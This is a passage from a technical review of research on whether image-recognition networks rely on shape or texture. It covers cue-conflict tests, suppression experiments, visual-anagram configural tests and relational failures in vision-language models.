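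The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on one set, then showed it a feature from one class beside a feature from another, such as a plus sign beside a blue circle. The network had to choose between the two classes, and its choice showed which feature it preferred. Preference rose roughly in line with the number of pixels a feature occupied. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the ranking reversed, whether the features were shapes, patterns or colours.

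Noise, by contrast, weakened the network's preference for a feature. Preference for the blue circle fell when its hue varied more from image to image, when its colour was closer to the green circle's, and when some training images of its class lacked it. When size and noise were controlled for, the network showed no strong preference for any type of feature.

This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding, from large letters made of small ones, that ordinary CNNs can learn shape as readily as texture. A network trained on ImageNet may still not use the two equally, because the cues in photographs are not balanced. An animal's outline changes with every pose, whereas its fur stays much the same, so shape may be the noisier cue in the training data. Pixel count is also an awkward measure for shape. A filled square has many pixels, but its shape lies in the contour, as Wolff and Wolff themselves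 assume when they explain the effect of shrinking an object.

### Colour and contours in the texture cue

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that style transfer copies colour and pieces of contour as well as surface detail. Some of the colour and contour comes from the source photographs. For example, the "bottle texture" that Geirhos and colleagues used shows many bottles, so a network that answers "bottle" may have recognised one of them by its shape.

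Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of leakage in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. For a range of networks, they measured how accurately each class was recognised by shape and by texture in the cue-conflict images, then compared the results with accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings. If style transfer separated the cues cleanly, shape accuracy across classes should have tracked accuracy on both silhouettes and drawings, and texture accuracy should have been unrelated to either. Instead, shape accuracy tracked accuracy on the edge drawings but not on the silhouettes, and texture accuracy was partly correlated with accuracy on the pure shape images.

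The strength of the two cues also varies between images. For example, a keyboard with elephant texture is almost impossible to recognize as a keyboard. In an online survey, Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture of cue-conflict images. Participants named 78% of the shapes correctly but only 42% of the textures. Like Hermann and colleagues' reanalysis, this result suggests that people chose the shape partly because the textures were hard to name.

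### Icons, missing labels and ratios

Participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons, which were small outline pictures of objects. Tartaglini et al. and Burgert et al. both suspect that these icons encouraged people to answer by shape. Someone who noticed both a cat's shape and an elephant's skin, and had no instruction about which to report, might click on the cat icon because it looked more like the picture. Neither group repeated the conflict experiment with written labels, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

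Restricting networks to the same 16 categories can also change their answers. If a network's most probable label is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test records "cat", because rabbits are not among the 16 categories. This may count as a correct shape answer. Kim and colleagues found that, when all labels were available, the CNNs they tested named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. With the restricted labels, the figures were 20% and 30%.

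This is a good reason to distrust the absolute numbers, but it doesn't support the claim that the experiment exaggerates texture bias. ResNet-50's shape bias was 19.4% with all labels and 22.2% with the restricted set, so the restriction slightly favoured shape.

The shape bias formula has a problem of its own, because it is a ratio. Take one network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, and another that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Their shape biases are

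8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8 and 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8

The second network is ten times as good at recognising both cues, but the scores are the same. A rise in shape bias can therefore mean that a network has become better at recognising shape or worse at recognising texture. The latter happened at the two smallest object sizes in Wolff and Wolff's experiment.

### A test with novel objects

Developmental psychologists measured shape bias in children long before anyone measured it in CNNs. In the usual procedure, the experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object, gives it a made-up name such as "dax", and asks which of two other objects is also a dax. One has the same shape as the first object and the other has the same texture. From about age two, children tend to choose the object with the same shape.

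Tartaglini and colleagues adapted this procedure for networks. An ImageNet network has no label for a dax, so they used the list of numbers that a network computes just before its final layer. They obtained a list for each of the three images and counted the candidate whose list was more similar to that of the first object as the network's choice. The measure was cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

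which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Every trial produces a choice, so the experimenters discard none.

They first used the cue-conflict images. With the original backgrounds, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose the shape match in about 2% of trials, but the share rose to slightly over half as they faded the background to white. A vision transformer and CLIP reached between 70% and 80%. The usual classification test gave a very similar pattern for the networks trained with labels.

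An untrained ResNet-50 also chose shape fairly often, which suggested a flaw in the test. The matching shapes occupied exactly the same pixels in both images, so a network could have matched them without any knowledge of shape. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions and varied their size. All the networks still chose shape more often than texture.

Finally, they combined 16 simple shapes with 16 photographs of textures to make 256 objects that no network had trained on. The networks chose shape less often with these objects, and most chose it less often as the objects became larger. Some preferred texture at the largest sizes. When the objects were in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 chose shape close to the expected 50% of the time, while the trained ResNet-50, the vision transformer and CLIP all chose shape more often than untrained versions of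 the same designs.

ImageNet training made ResNet-50 more sensitive to shape in this test, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such training teaches only texture. But the preference varied so much with size and position that no single figure describes it. The study also included no human participants, and it measured the similarity between two lists of numbers, which is different from testing whether the network gives two objects the same name.

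### Preference and reliance

All these experiments measure which of two cues prevails when they conflict. Burgert and colleagues argue that this is the wrong way to find out what a network needs to recognise ordinary photographs, where the cues agree. A network might follow the elephant skin whenever it conflicts with the cat's outline, yet still recognise a cat perfectly well with its fur smoothed away. It would prefer texture, but its reliance on texture, meaning the accuracy it loses when texture is weakened or absent, would be low.

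To measure reliance, they altered photographs in four ways:

- **Global shape.** Patch shuffling cuts the image into a 3 by 3 grid and rearranges the nine patches at random. Each patch is about 75 pixels wide.
- **Local shape.** The same procedure with a 6 by 6 grid produces 36 patches, each about 37 pixels wide.
- **Texture.** A bilateral filter smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- **Colour.** Conversion to greyscale removes all colour.

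The bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. If I(p) is the colour at position p, the weight of a neighbour at q is

w(p, q) = exp(−‖p − q‖² / 2σ_s²) × exp(−‖I(p) − I(q)‖² / 2σ_c²)

The first factor gives less weight to distant pixels, and the second to pixels of a different colour. The constants σ_s and σ_c set how quickly the weights fall. For a black cat against a pale wall, a pixel just inside the outline is averaged mainly with other dark pixels, so the fur becomes smooth but the outline stays fairly sharp.

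The study used 20 participants and 50 photographs from each of the 16 familiar categories. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, for 200 ms, and clicked a written category name or a button marked "not clear". The table shows what share of their accuracy on the original photographs people and networks kept after each change. The modern ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the standard one but was trained for much longer and with more varied changes to the training images.

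| | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling small patches reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy far more than smoothing the texture did. People showed a similar pattern but lost much less accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

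Training made a large difference. With small shuffled patches, the modern version of ResNet-50 retained more than twice as much accuracy as the older one. Some of this gain may come from practice, because its training included pasting a rectangle from one photograph into another and erasing rectangles at random, which creates abrupt borders like those from patch shuffling. But better training recipes did not help every network. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two other CNNs, retained only 24.0% and 21.7%.

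CLIP came closest to people on all four changes. Burgert and colleagues suggest that this is because it learned from captions, but CLIP also trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, far more images than ImageNet contains. This comparison cannot separate the effect of captions from the effect of more data.

#### Medical and satellite images

Reliance also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five collections of medical images and five collections of images taken from above, such as satellite photographs of farmland and housing. Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical collections, which makes sense for stained tissue and skin conditions. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which were already greyscale. Smoothing texture moderately reduced accuracy on tissue slides and blood cells but made little difference for images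 of the retina or skin.

Networks trained on the aerial images relied most on texture. Smoothing the texture greatly reduced accuracy on all five collections, and converting the images to greyscale also reduced it. A field or a residential district has no characteristic outline, so surface pattern is one of the few cues available. Some networks that had first trained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less accuracy without texture or colour. The cues a network relies on therefore depend partly on its current task and partly on what it learned earlier.

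### How much the suppression results show

Comparing shape and texture is fair only if the changes to the images remove similar amounts of each, and they probably did not. Burgert and colleagues measured texture by how much brightness varies within small windows and by the amount of fine detail in the image. They measured shape by comparing edges before and after each change. A bilateral filter with almost the same settings left 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. ResNet-50 therefore reached its 79.5% accuracy with about half the texture still in place.

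These percentages are not on a common scale. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) shifted a photograph sideways by five pixels. The object was just as easy to recognise, but the shape measures dropped sharply because the edges were no longer in their original positions. A low score therefore does not always mean that the shape has been lost.

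The choice of photographs also matters. Most were those that a pretrained ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, though some of airplanes, knives and ovens were added by hand. Confident classifications tend to come from clear, typical pictures, in which other cues may make up for missing texture. Burgert and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where it retained an average of only 62% of its accuracy after the texture filter. That is a considerable loss if CNNs rely little on texture. It retained only 24% after local patch shuffling, which reduced accuracy more than the texture filter did in 88% of the classes. Both figures were probably lower than they would have been with 16 classes, because telling 1,000 classes apart is harder.

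Patch shuffling has side effects too, because it adds a grid of false edges to the picture. As a control, the researchers copied the borders from a shuffled image onto the intact photograph. With an 8 by 8 grid, these lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's score to 0.540, compared with 0.069 for full shuffling. The lines therefore explain a good part of the effect for this network, but not all of it. ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, still scored 0.911 with the lines.

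Despite the number of trials, the human data are limited, since only about four of the 20 people saw any one of the five versions of each photograph. With small shuffled patches, people scored 76.3% and the standard ResNet-50 scored 27.6%, a difference too large for the small sample to explain. The networks were also scored more strictly, since an answer counted only if its probability exceeded 0.5. When the researchers took the most probable category instead, the ResNet-50's score rose to 36.1%, still far below the human score.

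The hardest problem is deciding what to call the information that shuffling destroys. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and shape as contours and spatial arrangement, including those of small parts. Geirhos and colleagues' definition allows a texture to contain small shapes as long as they repeat, so a leopard's spots count as texture even though they have contours. Cutting an image into 37-pixel patches breaks up whatever crosses a patch border, including spots, tufts of fur and brickwork as well as eyes and ears.

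BagNet-33 is limited to 33-pixel windows, and only about 2% of the possible positions for such a window lie entirely inside a 37-pixel patch. At all the others, the window straddles at least one false border. This shuffling would therefore greatly reduce the accuracy of a network that worked purely by voting on small regions, whether its votes came from fur or from the curve of an ear. The drop in ResNet-50's accuracy is good evidence that it depends on intact regions a few dozen pixels wide, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the shape or the texture in those regions.

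### Comparing shape and texture at equal damage

Jiang and colleagues tried to put the two kinds of suppression on a common scale. They described each image by a fixed set of measurements of detail at different scales and positions, without using a neural network. Using the clean photographs, they then found the combinations of these measurements that best separated the 16 categories. Let J be the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The Semantic Degradation Index of an altered set of images is

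SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean

An SDI of 0 means the categories are as well separated as before. If J falls from 2 to 1, the SDI is 0.5.

They replaced patch shuffling with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly and creates no false borders, and they used ordinary Gaussian blur to suppress texture. They applied both at many strengths so that they could compare them at similar SDI values. In this comparison, all five CNNs retained less accuracy under blur than under distortion. This reverses Burgert and colleagues' result and supports a stronger reliance on texture.

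The reversal is not yet settled. Blur removes fine contours along with texture, whereas smooth bending leaves most pieces of contour recognisable and mainly disturbs the overall form. If ResNet-50 depends on local shape, as Burgert and colleagues believe, it should cope better with bending than with blur. The SDI measures how well one set of simple image statistics separates the categories, and those statistics may not match the information available to a person or a trained network. The researchers also calculated its baseline from the same 800 photographs they used to fit the combinations of statistics that separate the categories, so the clean categories probably look better separated than they would in new images.

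The two studies show that the ranking of shape and texture depends on how researchers suppress them. A loss of accuracy reflects both what the network relied on and how much the alteration destroyed, and researchers have not yet agreed on how to separate the two.

### A new set of test images

Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS to replace the cue-conflict images used to measure preference for shape or texture. Its 6,000 images cover 20 categories, ten with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses and clocks, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries and cheetahs. To make a shape image, they isolated the object, blurred its surface and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranged them.

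They checked how consistently people recognised the images using Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between observers:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P is how often pairs of observers agree and P_e is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa rose from 0.29 in the cue-conflict set to 0.80 in the new one for textures, and from 0.73 to 0.98 for shapes. The low value for the old textures confirms that people often could not tell what those textures were supposed to represent. Shape was still the easier cue in the new set, where people named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

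The new score uses the network's full list of labels. Instead of counting only first answers, it takes the rank r of the correct label in each image and averages 1/r over the images. A correct first answer earns 1, a correct second answer earns 1/2, and so on. Suppose the correct labels for three shape images come first, second and fourth, and those for three texture images come first, first and second. Then

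shape sensitivity = (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58

texture sensitivity = (1 + 1 + 1/2) / 3 = 0.83

shape preference = 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.83) = 0.41

The preference is still a ratio, but the two sensitivities appear beside it, which distinguishes a network that is poor at both cues from one that is good at both. This is useful for networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations. One ResNet-50 with strong training of this kind had a shape bias of 74% on the cue-conflict images, compared with 22% for the standard version. On the new images, its shape sensitivity was 0.43, below the standard network's 0.56, so its higher shape bias was evidently not a sign that it recognised shapes better.

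Kim and colleagues report that the standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on the new images and 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The sensitivities in their appendix, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give 0.50 rather than 0.49, but either value means the network has no clear preference on the new images. The test can detect a clear preference, since BagNet-9, whose windows are only 9 pixels wide, had a texture sensitivity of 0.72 and a shape sensitivity of 0.05.

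The balanced result depends on the categories, however. Kim and colleagues chose objects that are easy to identify by one cue or the other. When they used less distinctive categories, training methods meant to strengthen reliance on shape no longer significantly increased shape preference. They take this as a reason to use distinctive categories, but it also means that ResNet-50's figure of 0.49 applies to these 20 categories and could be quite different for others, such as dog breeds and kitchen utensils.

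REFINED-BIAS also changes the meaning of "preference". Each of its images contains either a shape cue or a texture cue, so the two never conflict. The score compares how well a network recognises objects from each cue. A network could be equally good at both and still follow texture whenever they conflict, which is the situation the original experiment tested.

### What survives of the original claim

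The original finding still stands. People mostly classified the cue-conflict images by shape, while ImageNet-trained CNNs mostly classified the same images by texture. Hard-to-name textures and shape-like icons may have raised the human shape score of 95.9%, and the background certainly lowered ResNet-50's. Neither Wolff and Wolff nor Tartaglini and colleagues tested people on the masked images, so the size of the gap under fairer conditions is unknown.

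The evidence contradicts the stronger claim that CNNs are texture classifiers by nature. The same ResNet-50 can have a shape bias of 21% or 88% depending on the background and the size of the object. A ResNet-18 shows no strong preference when shape and texture signals are balanced, and changes in training alter both preference and reliance. A shape bias of 22% describes one network's answers to one set of images and does not mean that texture supplies 78% of the information the network uses.

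The evidence better supports the narrower claim that standard ImageNet-trained CNNs depend more than people do on detail within small regions. This claim is consistent with the accuracy of BagNets and with Burgert and colleagues' own results, in which ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy with small shuffled patches and people kept 76%. Whether that detail counts as texture or local shape depends partly on how the terms are defined.

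The experiments are much less informative about global shape. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy when the image was cut into nine pieces and shuffled, presumably because a 75-pixel piece can hold a whole face or wheel. If people can name the object from one piece, a network's success on the same image does not show that it used the arrangement of the pieces. Testing that requires images in which the parts stay the same and only their arrangement determines the object.

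## Sensitivity to the arrangement of parts

A network can have a high shape bias and still be completely insensitive to how an object's parts fit together. A network that recognised cats by the curve of an ear would label the cat with elephant skin "cat", because the ear keeps its outline, and the experimenter would count this as a shape answer. But the network would also answer "cat" if the ear grew out of the animal's back.

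### Silhouettes with a reversed lower half

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, used animal silhouettes to test sensitivity to the arrangement of parts. They cut each silhouette across the middle, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves. A bear facing left, for example, ends up with its head above its hind legs. The result keeps nearly every stretch of the original contour, although those in the lower half are mirrored.

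The change made the animals harder for people to recognise but had little effect on the networks. This is consistent with the networks having relied on pieces of contour, and people having also used the way the pieces fit together. The result agrees with the earlier test by Baker and colleagues, which used only six scrambled silhouettes.

Describing an outline as a sum of waves running around it also separates overall form from local contour. The slow waves give the overall form, and the fast ones add small bumps and corners. *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase* reports that people are much more sensitive than networks to the slow waves.

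Reversing half of a silhouette is a limited test of sensitivity to arrangement. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reversal doesn't change a symmetrical shape, such as a turtle viewed from above, and that black silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. Networks also struggle with intact silhouettes. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* cites earlier work in which networks classified about 40% of them correctly, which leaves less room for accuracy to fall when half of the silhouette is reversed.

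CNNs can learn arrangement, however. In 2024, *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* described tests of CNNs trained to identify faces. Changing the spacing of the eyes, nose and mouth altered these networks' internal representations more than replacing the eyes or mouth with another person's. All faces have the same parts in roughly the same places, so small differences in spacing help to tell one person from another. They are much less useful for telling a bear from a frog. In the paper's own example, the positions of the windows don't help much in deciding that a building is a house.

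### Finding the intact photograph

In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023), Wen, Li and colleagues used photographs instead of silhouettes. They made two scrambled versions of each of 2,400 ImageNet photographs with Gatys and colleagues' texture synthesis method, which preserves local detail but loses the overall arrangement. The task was to pick the odd one out of the three images, normally the original.

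To obtain a network's choice, the researchers took the list of numbers a_i that its final layer computes for each image i. They then calculated the average distance from each list to the other two:

D_i = ½ Σ_{j≠i} (1 − cos(a_i, a_j))

The network's choice is the image with the largest D. If the original is 0.4 from one scrambled version and 0.5 from the other, and the scrambled versions are 0.3 apart, then D is 0.45 for the original and 0.35 and 0.40 for the scrambled versions, so the choice is correct. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

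Thirty-two people did the same task, with 800 ms to view the three images and another 1.2 seconds to answer. After every ten trials, they did one with the original, its mirror image and a single scrambled version, which discouraged them from simply looking for a normal picture.

| Observer | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| People | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 69.4% |
| ResNet-50, stylised images only | 52.6% |
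| ResNet-50, ordinary and stylised images | 73.3% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B), trained with labels | 54.8% |
| ViT-B, trained without labels (DINO) | 74.9% |
| ViT-B, trained without labels (MAE) | 93.7% |

The ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images had the highest shape bias of all the networks in the study, but it was worse than the standard version at finding the intact photograph. Maps of the pixels that most affected the output of a network trained with stylised images suggest why. For a picture of an owl, these pixels were concentrated around one eye. An eye remains recognisable in almost any painting style, so a network can rely on the eye instead of texture, without using the rest of the bird.

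Wen and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 to put scrambled images into separate classes from intact ones. Its score on the odd-one-out task rose to 98.6%, but its accuracy on stylised photographs was 24.9%, slightly below the standard network's 26.1%. Adding stylised images to the training instead doubled accuracy on stylised photographs to 52.2% but raised the odd-one-out score by only about four points. The researchers conclude that resistance to style changes and sensitivity to global structure are independent. Their smaller experiment with ten classes complicates this conclusion, since training on scrambled images also raised accuracy on stylised ones, from 54.4% to 71.6%.

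#### Learning without labels

The best network in the table was a masked autoencoder (MAE), which is trained to fill in the pixels of missing parts of images. To find out why this training helped, Wen and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict a patch's position in the image using only the transformer's list of numbers for that patch. Position became much harder to recover in the deeper layers of the transformer trained with labels, but remained easy to recover in the masked autoencoder.

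Gestalt psychology studied how people group separate elements into wholes, which suggests looking for processing that spans an entire object. The masked autoencoder showed some sign of this. In its last layer, attention (the weighted mixing of patches) tended to cover the whole object, while in the transformer trained with labels it was concentrated on a small part. However, an attention map does not prove that the network grouped the parts into one form.

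The odd-one-out task also has a weakness, since a network can pass it without recognising anything. Besides rearranging parts, texture synthesis can blend the object into the background, and it may leave the same faint artefacts in both scrambled versions. A network that detected either difference would choose the original. The 98.6% score is especially open to this explanation because that network was trained on scrambled images made in nearly the same way.

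### Two animals from the same pieces

Doshi and colleagues built a test that requires a network to name the object. It uses visual anagrams, each a pair of images made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces may form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

They made the pairs with a diffusion model, a network that generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time, guided by a text prompt. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the picture twice. One estimate uses the picture as it stands and guides it towards a wolf. For the other, the researchers rearrange the picture's 16 squares and guide the result towards an elephant. They then put the squares of the second estimate back in their original places and add it to the first:

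ε = ε_wolf + Π⁻¹(ε_elephant)

Here Π⁻¹ undoes the rearrangement. Removing this combined noise moves the picture towards a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. After many steps, each square serves as part of both animals. The prompts asked for black paint on a grey background, so that colour and surface would give no clue to the animal.

The set has 72 pairs and nine categories: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. A network earns credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. For N pairs,

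Configural Shape Score = (1/N) Σ_i 1[both images of pair i correct]

where the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Random guessing would get both right with probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%, which is less than one pair in the set.

The test is strict because both answers must be correct. A system that only identified the pieces would give the same answer to both images, since the pieces are the same. It would score zero even if it answered correctly for half of all the images.

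A network might not need the overall arrangement of the squares, because rearranging them creates new joins and it might recognise an animal from the contour at a single join. Cropping the 256-pixel images to 224 pixels also trims 16 pixels from each side, so the visible parts of the outer squares differ slightly within a pair. BagNets could have used such local differences, but BagNet-9 named both animals in only two pairs, BagNet-17 in one and BagNet-33 in four, so local detail of up to 33 pixels is evidently not enough.

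People saw each of the 144 images for 750 ms, then saw a noise mask and chose one of nine icons. The highest-scoring networks came close to the human score.

### Which networks succeed

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. A standard ResNet-50 had a Configural Shape Score of 16.67%, or 12 of the 72 pairs. Scores differed widely even between networks of similar design and accuracy. A ViT-B/16 trained with ImageNet labels had a top-1 accuracy of 76.35% on ImageNet and a Configural Shape Score of 23.61% (17 pairs). SigLIP uses a vision transformer of the same size but is trained, like CLIP, to match images with captions. Its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower, at 74.96%, but its Configural Shape Score was 77.78% (56 pairs).

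The researchers took the ViT's answer from its scores for ImageNet labels, and SigLIP's from how closely each image matched a text prompt for each category. SigLIP was also trained on far more images. Because of these differences, the comparison does not isolate what made SigLIP better, but it does show that ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to sensitivity to arrangement.

Doshi and colleagues argue that the low-scoring networks could cope with pictures in black paint, because they often named one animal of a pair correctly and failed on the other. With only 72 pairs, each pair is worth 1.4 points, so small differences between networks mean little. The broad ranking is solid, however, because the 86 scores on a larger set of 1,440 pairs correlated almost perfectly with the originals (r = 0.99).

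#### Comparison with shape bias

The Configural Shape Score had a correlation of 0.64 with shape bias across the networks. Squaring this gives 0.41, so each measure accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Doshi and colleagues did not use the ordinary shape bias formula here. Their version also takes account of how often a network names the shape at all:

corrected shape bias = √(N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)) × √(N_shape / N_trials)

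The corrected shape bias can distinguish networks that have the same ordinary shape bias, which is a ratio. Two networks that name the shape in 8% and 80% of cue-conflict images can both have an ordinary shape bias of 0.8, but their corrected values are then 0.25 and 0.80.

Even with this correction, stylised training and adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it, raised shape bias but had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score. Stronger alterations raised shape bias further but not the score. A third method, in which each layer passes on only the output of its most active units, showed the same pattern. Wen and colleagues' conclusion about stylised training therefore holds in a test that requires the network to name the object.

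The Configural Shape Score also predicted some other abilities better than shape bias did. Its correlation with robustness to image noise was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. Its correlation with a measure of whether a network relies on the object or the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. These correlations can't establish that sensitivity to arrangement causes the other abilities, because larger and better-trained networks may improve in all of them together.

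#### Training objective and position

Vision transformers trained either on captions or without labels scored highest. Doshi and colleagues think the training objective is the main reason. DINOv2, one of the best families of networks trained without labels, learns to make its output for a small crop of a photograph match a second network's output for a larger crop, and to do this well it has to relate a part to the whole. Captions could have a similar effect, since a caption describes the whole picture even when the network receives only a crop. This is plausible, but the researchers did not train the same network with and without such an objective.

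Doshi and colleagues consider the masked autoencoder's task, filling in missing pixels, insufficient on its own, while Wen and colleagues found that a masked autoencoder did better than people. These findings need not conflict, because the two tests require different things. A network that can restore missing pixels must keep track of what belongs where, which is enough to tell an intact photograph from a scrambled one, but it can do this without having learned which arrangements of parts make up a wolf.

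The way a transformer represents position also matters. The standard ViT-B/16 attaches a learned code to each location in the image, and it scored 23.61%. Versions that instead represent the offset between two patches, such as "three to the left and one up", scored between 38.89% and 52.77%. All of these models learned from labels, so if their training was otherwise similar, a large improvement requires neither captions nor learning without labels.

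### Blocking communication between distant patches

In a transformer, information passes between patches only through attention, so an experimenter can cut particular connections and see what fails. Doshi and colleagues did this with a DINOv2 network that scored 61.11%. The network divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, which is much smaller than the 64-pixel pieces of the anagrams.

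In one condition, each patch could draw information only from patches within one or two steps of it, counting steps up, down, left and right. In the other, it could draw information only from patches further away. The researchers restricted one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. They never restricted the class token, an extra list of numbers that belongs to no patch and gathers information from all of them for the final answer.

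Restricting patches to their near neighbours in a middle layer greatly reduced the Configural Shape Score, while the same restriction in the early and late layers reduced it much less. Removing the near neighbours had little effect in any layer. The restriction to near neighbours mattered less in the lower-scoring ViT-B/16, as one would expect if that network made less use of distant patches.

The probable explanation is that a piece of an anagram is ambiguous. A dark curve might be the back of a wolf or part of an elephant's ear, and only the other pieces show which it is. The early layers describe each patch largely on its own. The middle layers add information from distant parts of the image, so the description of the curve changes with its surroundings. Without that exchange, the later layers have to combine descriptions that are still ambiguous, even though the class token can collect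 all of them.

However, the two conditions are not equally severe. For a patch away from the edge, the area within two steps contains 13 of the 256 patches, counting the patch itself. Keeping only near neighbours therefore removes 243 patches, whereas keeping only distant ones removes 13. Some of the difference between the conditions could be due to how many patches were removed rather than how far away they were. A control that removed 243 patches at random would help test this. The difference between layers is more convincing, because the same restriction removed the same number of connections in each.

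A second experiment cut long-range connections in every layer before a chosen point, or in every layer after it. In all four sizes of DINOv2, performance fell most from cuts in the middle layers. Together, the experiments are good evidence that these networks need long-range connections in the middle layers to solve anagrams, though they don't show exactly what those connections compute.

Researchers can look for the same change in networks without attention by comparing representations. Doshi and colleagues measured how similar a network's representations were for two images made of the same pieces, and for two images of the same animal made of different pieces. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a caption-trained model that also scored 77.78%, shared pieces made two images more similar. By the last layers, shared pieces made no difference and the animal determined the similarity. In ResNet-50,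 shared pieces affected similarity more than the animal did in every layer.

In a follow-up, *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) separated information about where a patch is from information about what it contains. In high-scoring networks, the spatial layout stayed intact into the deeper layers, while the information about contents included more and more context. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that position was easy to recover from the masked autoencoder but hard to recover from the transformer trained with labels.

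### Why people can still recognise shuffled pictures

People kept almost all their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues cut photographs into nine pieces and shuffled the pieces, which seems odd if people are so sensitive to arrangement. *Robustness of Humans and Machines on Object Recognition* (2022) likewise reports that people withstand extreme distortions of an image's structure.

The two findings are compatible because people can use a cue without needing it. One piece of a shuffled photograph can still contain a whole face. If a single piece is enough for recognition in 95% of photographs, shuffling can reduce accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, however much people use the arrangement in intact photographs.

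People can't rely on a distinctive part, such as a face, to identify flipped silhouettes or anagrams, because a silhouette has no face and each piece of an anagram belongs equally to two animals. Their success with anagrams shows that they can use the arrangement of parts, although they often recognize shuffled photographs without it.

### Relations and word order in vision-language models

How objects are arranged relative to each other also matters. A horse eating grass and a horse standing behind a fence may involve equally familiar things, but in different relations. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether VLMs distinguish such relations. They had four models of the time, including CLIP and BLIP, each choose the caption that best matched an image.

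In the relation test, the wrong caption swapped the two objects, as in "the grass is eating the horse". BLIP gave that caption a probability of 81%. Across 23,937 such cases, most models scored near or below the 50% expected from guessing. With each type of relation weighted equally, BLIP was right 66% of the time for spatial relations and 56% for verbs, and CLIP 56% and 61%. A second test swapped properties, for example changing a crouched cat and an open door to an open cat and a crouched door. BLIP scored 88% on this test, but CLIP only 62%. A third test presented the correct caption alongside four versions with the words in a different order.

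These weaknesses had gone largely unnoticed because such models are usually tested on retrieval, where the model has to find the right picture for a caption among thousands, or the right caption for a picture. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of the captions, or cut the pictures into strips or nine squares and shuffled those, most models did only slightly worse. If only one picture in the collection has a horse, grass and a zebra, those words in any order are enough to find it.

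CLIP's training resembles this test. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their captions, and the model learns to match each image to its own caption among the N. The other captions usually describe quite different scenes, so the model has little need to learn who is eating what. To increase that need, the researchers gave each image an additional, wrong caption made by swapping words in the right one, doubling the number of captions to 2N. They also put very similar images in the same batch. They trained CLIP further on COCO photographs with these changes and called the result NegCLIP.

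| Test | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Properties | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO captions | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k captions | 20% | 59% | 91% |

These gains may overstate how much NegCLIP learned about pictures. A caption in which grass eats a horse is implausible, and one with shuffled words is usually bad English, so a model could reject many wrong captions without using the image. NegCLIP was also trained on similar swaps. The flaw in the test makes the original failures more striking, since CLIP scored poorly even though the wording alone was often enough to identify the right caption.

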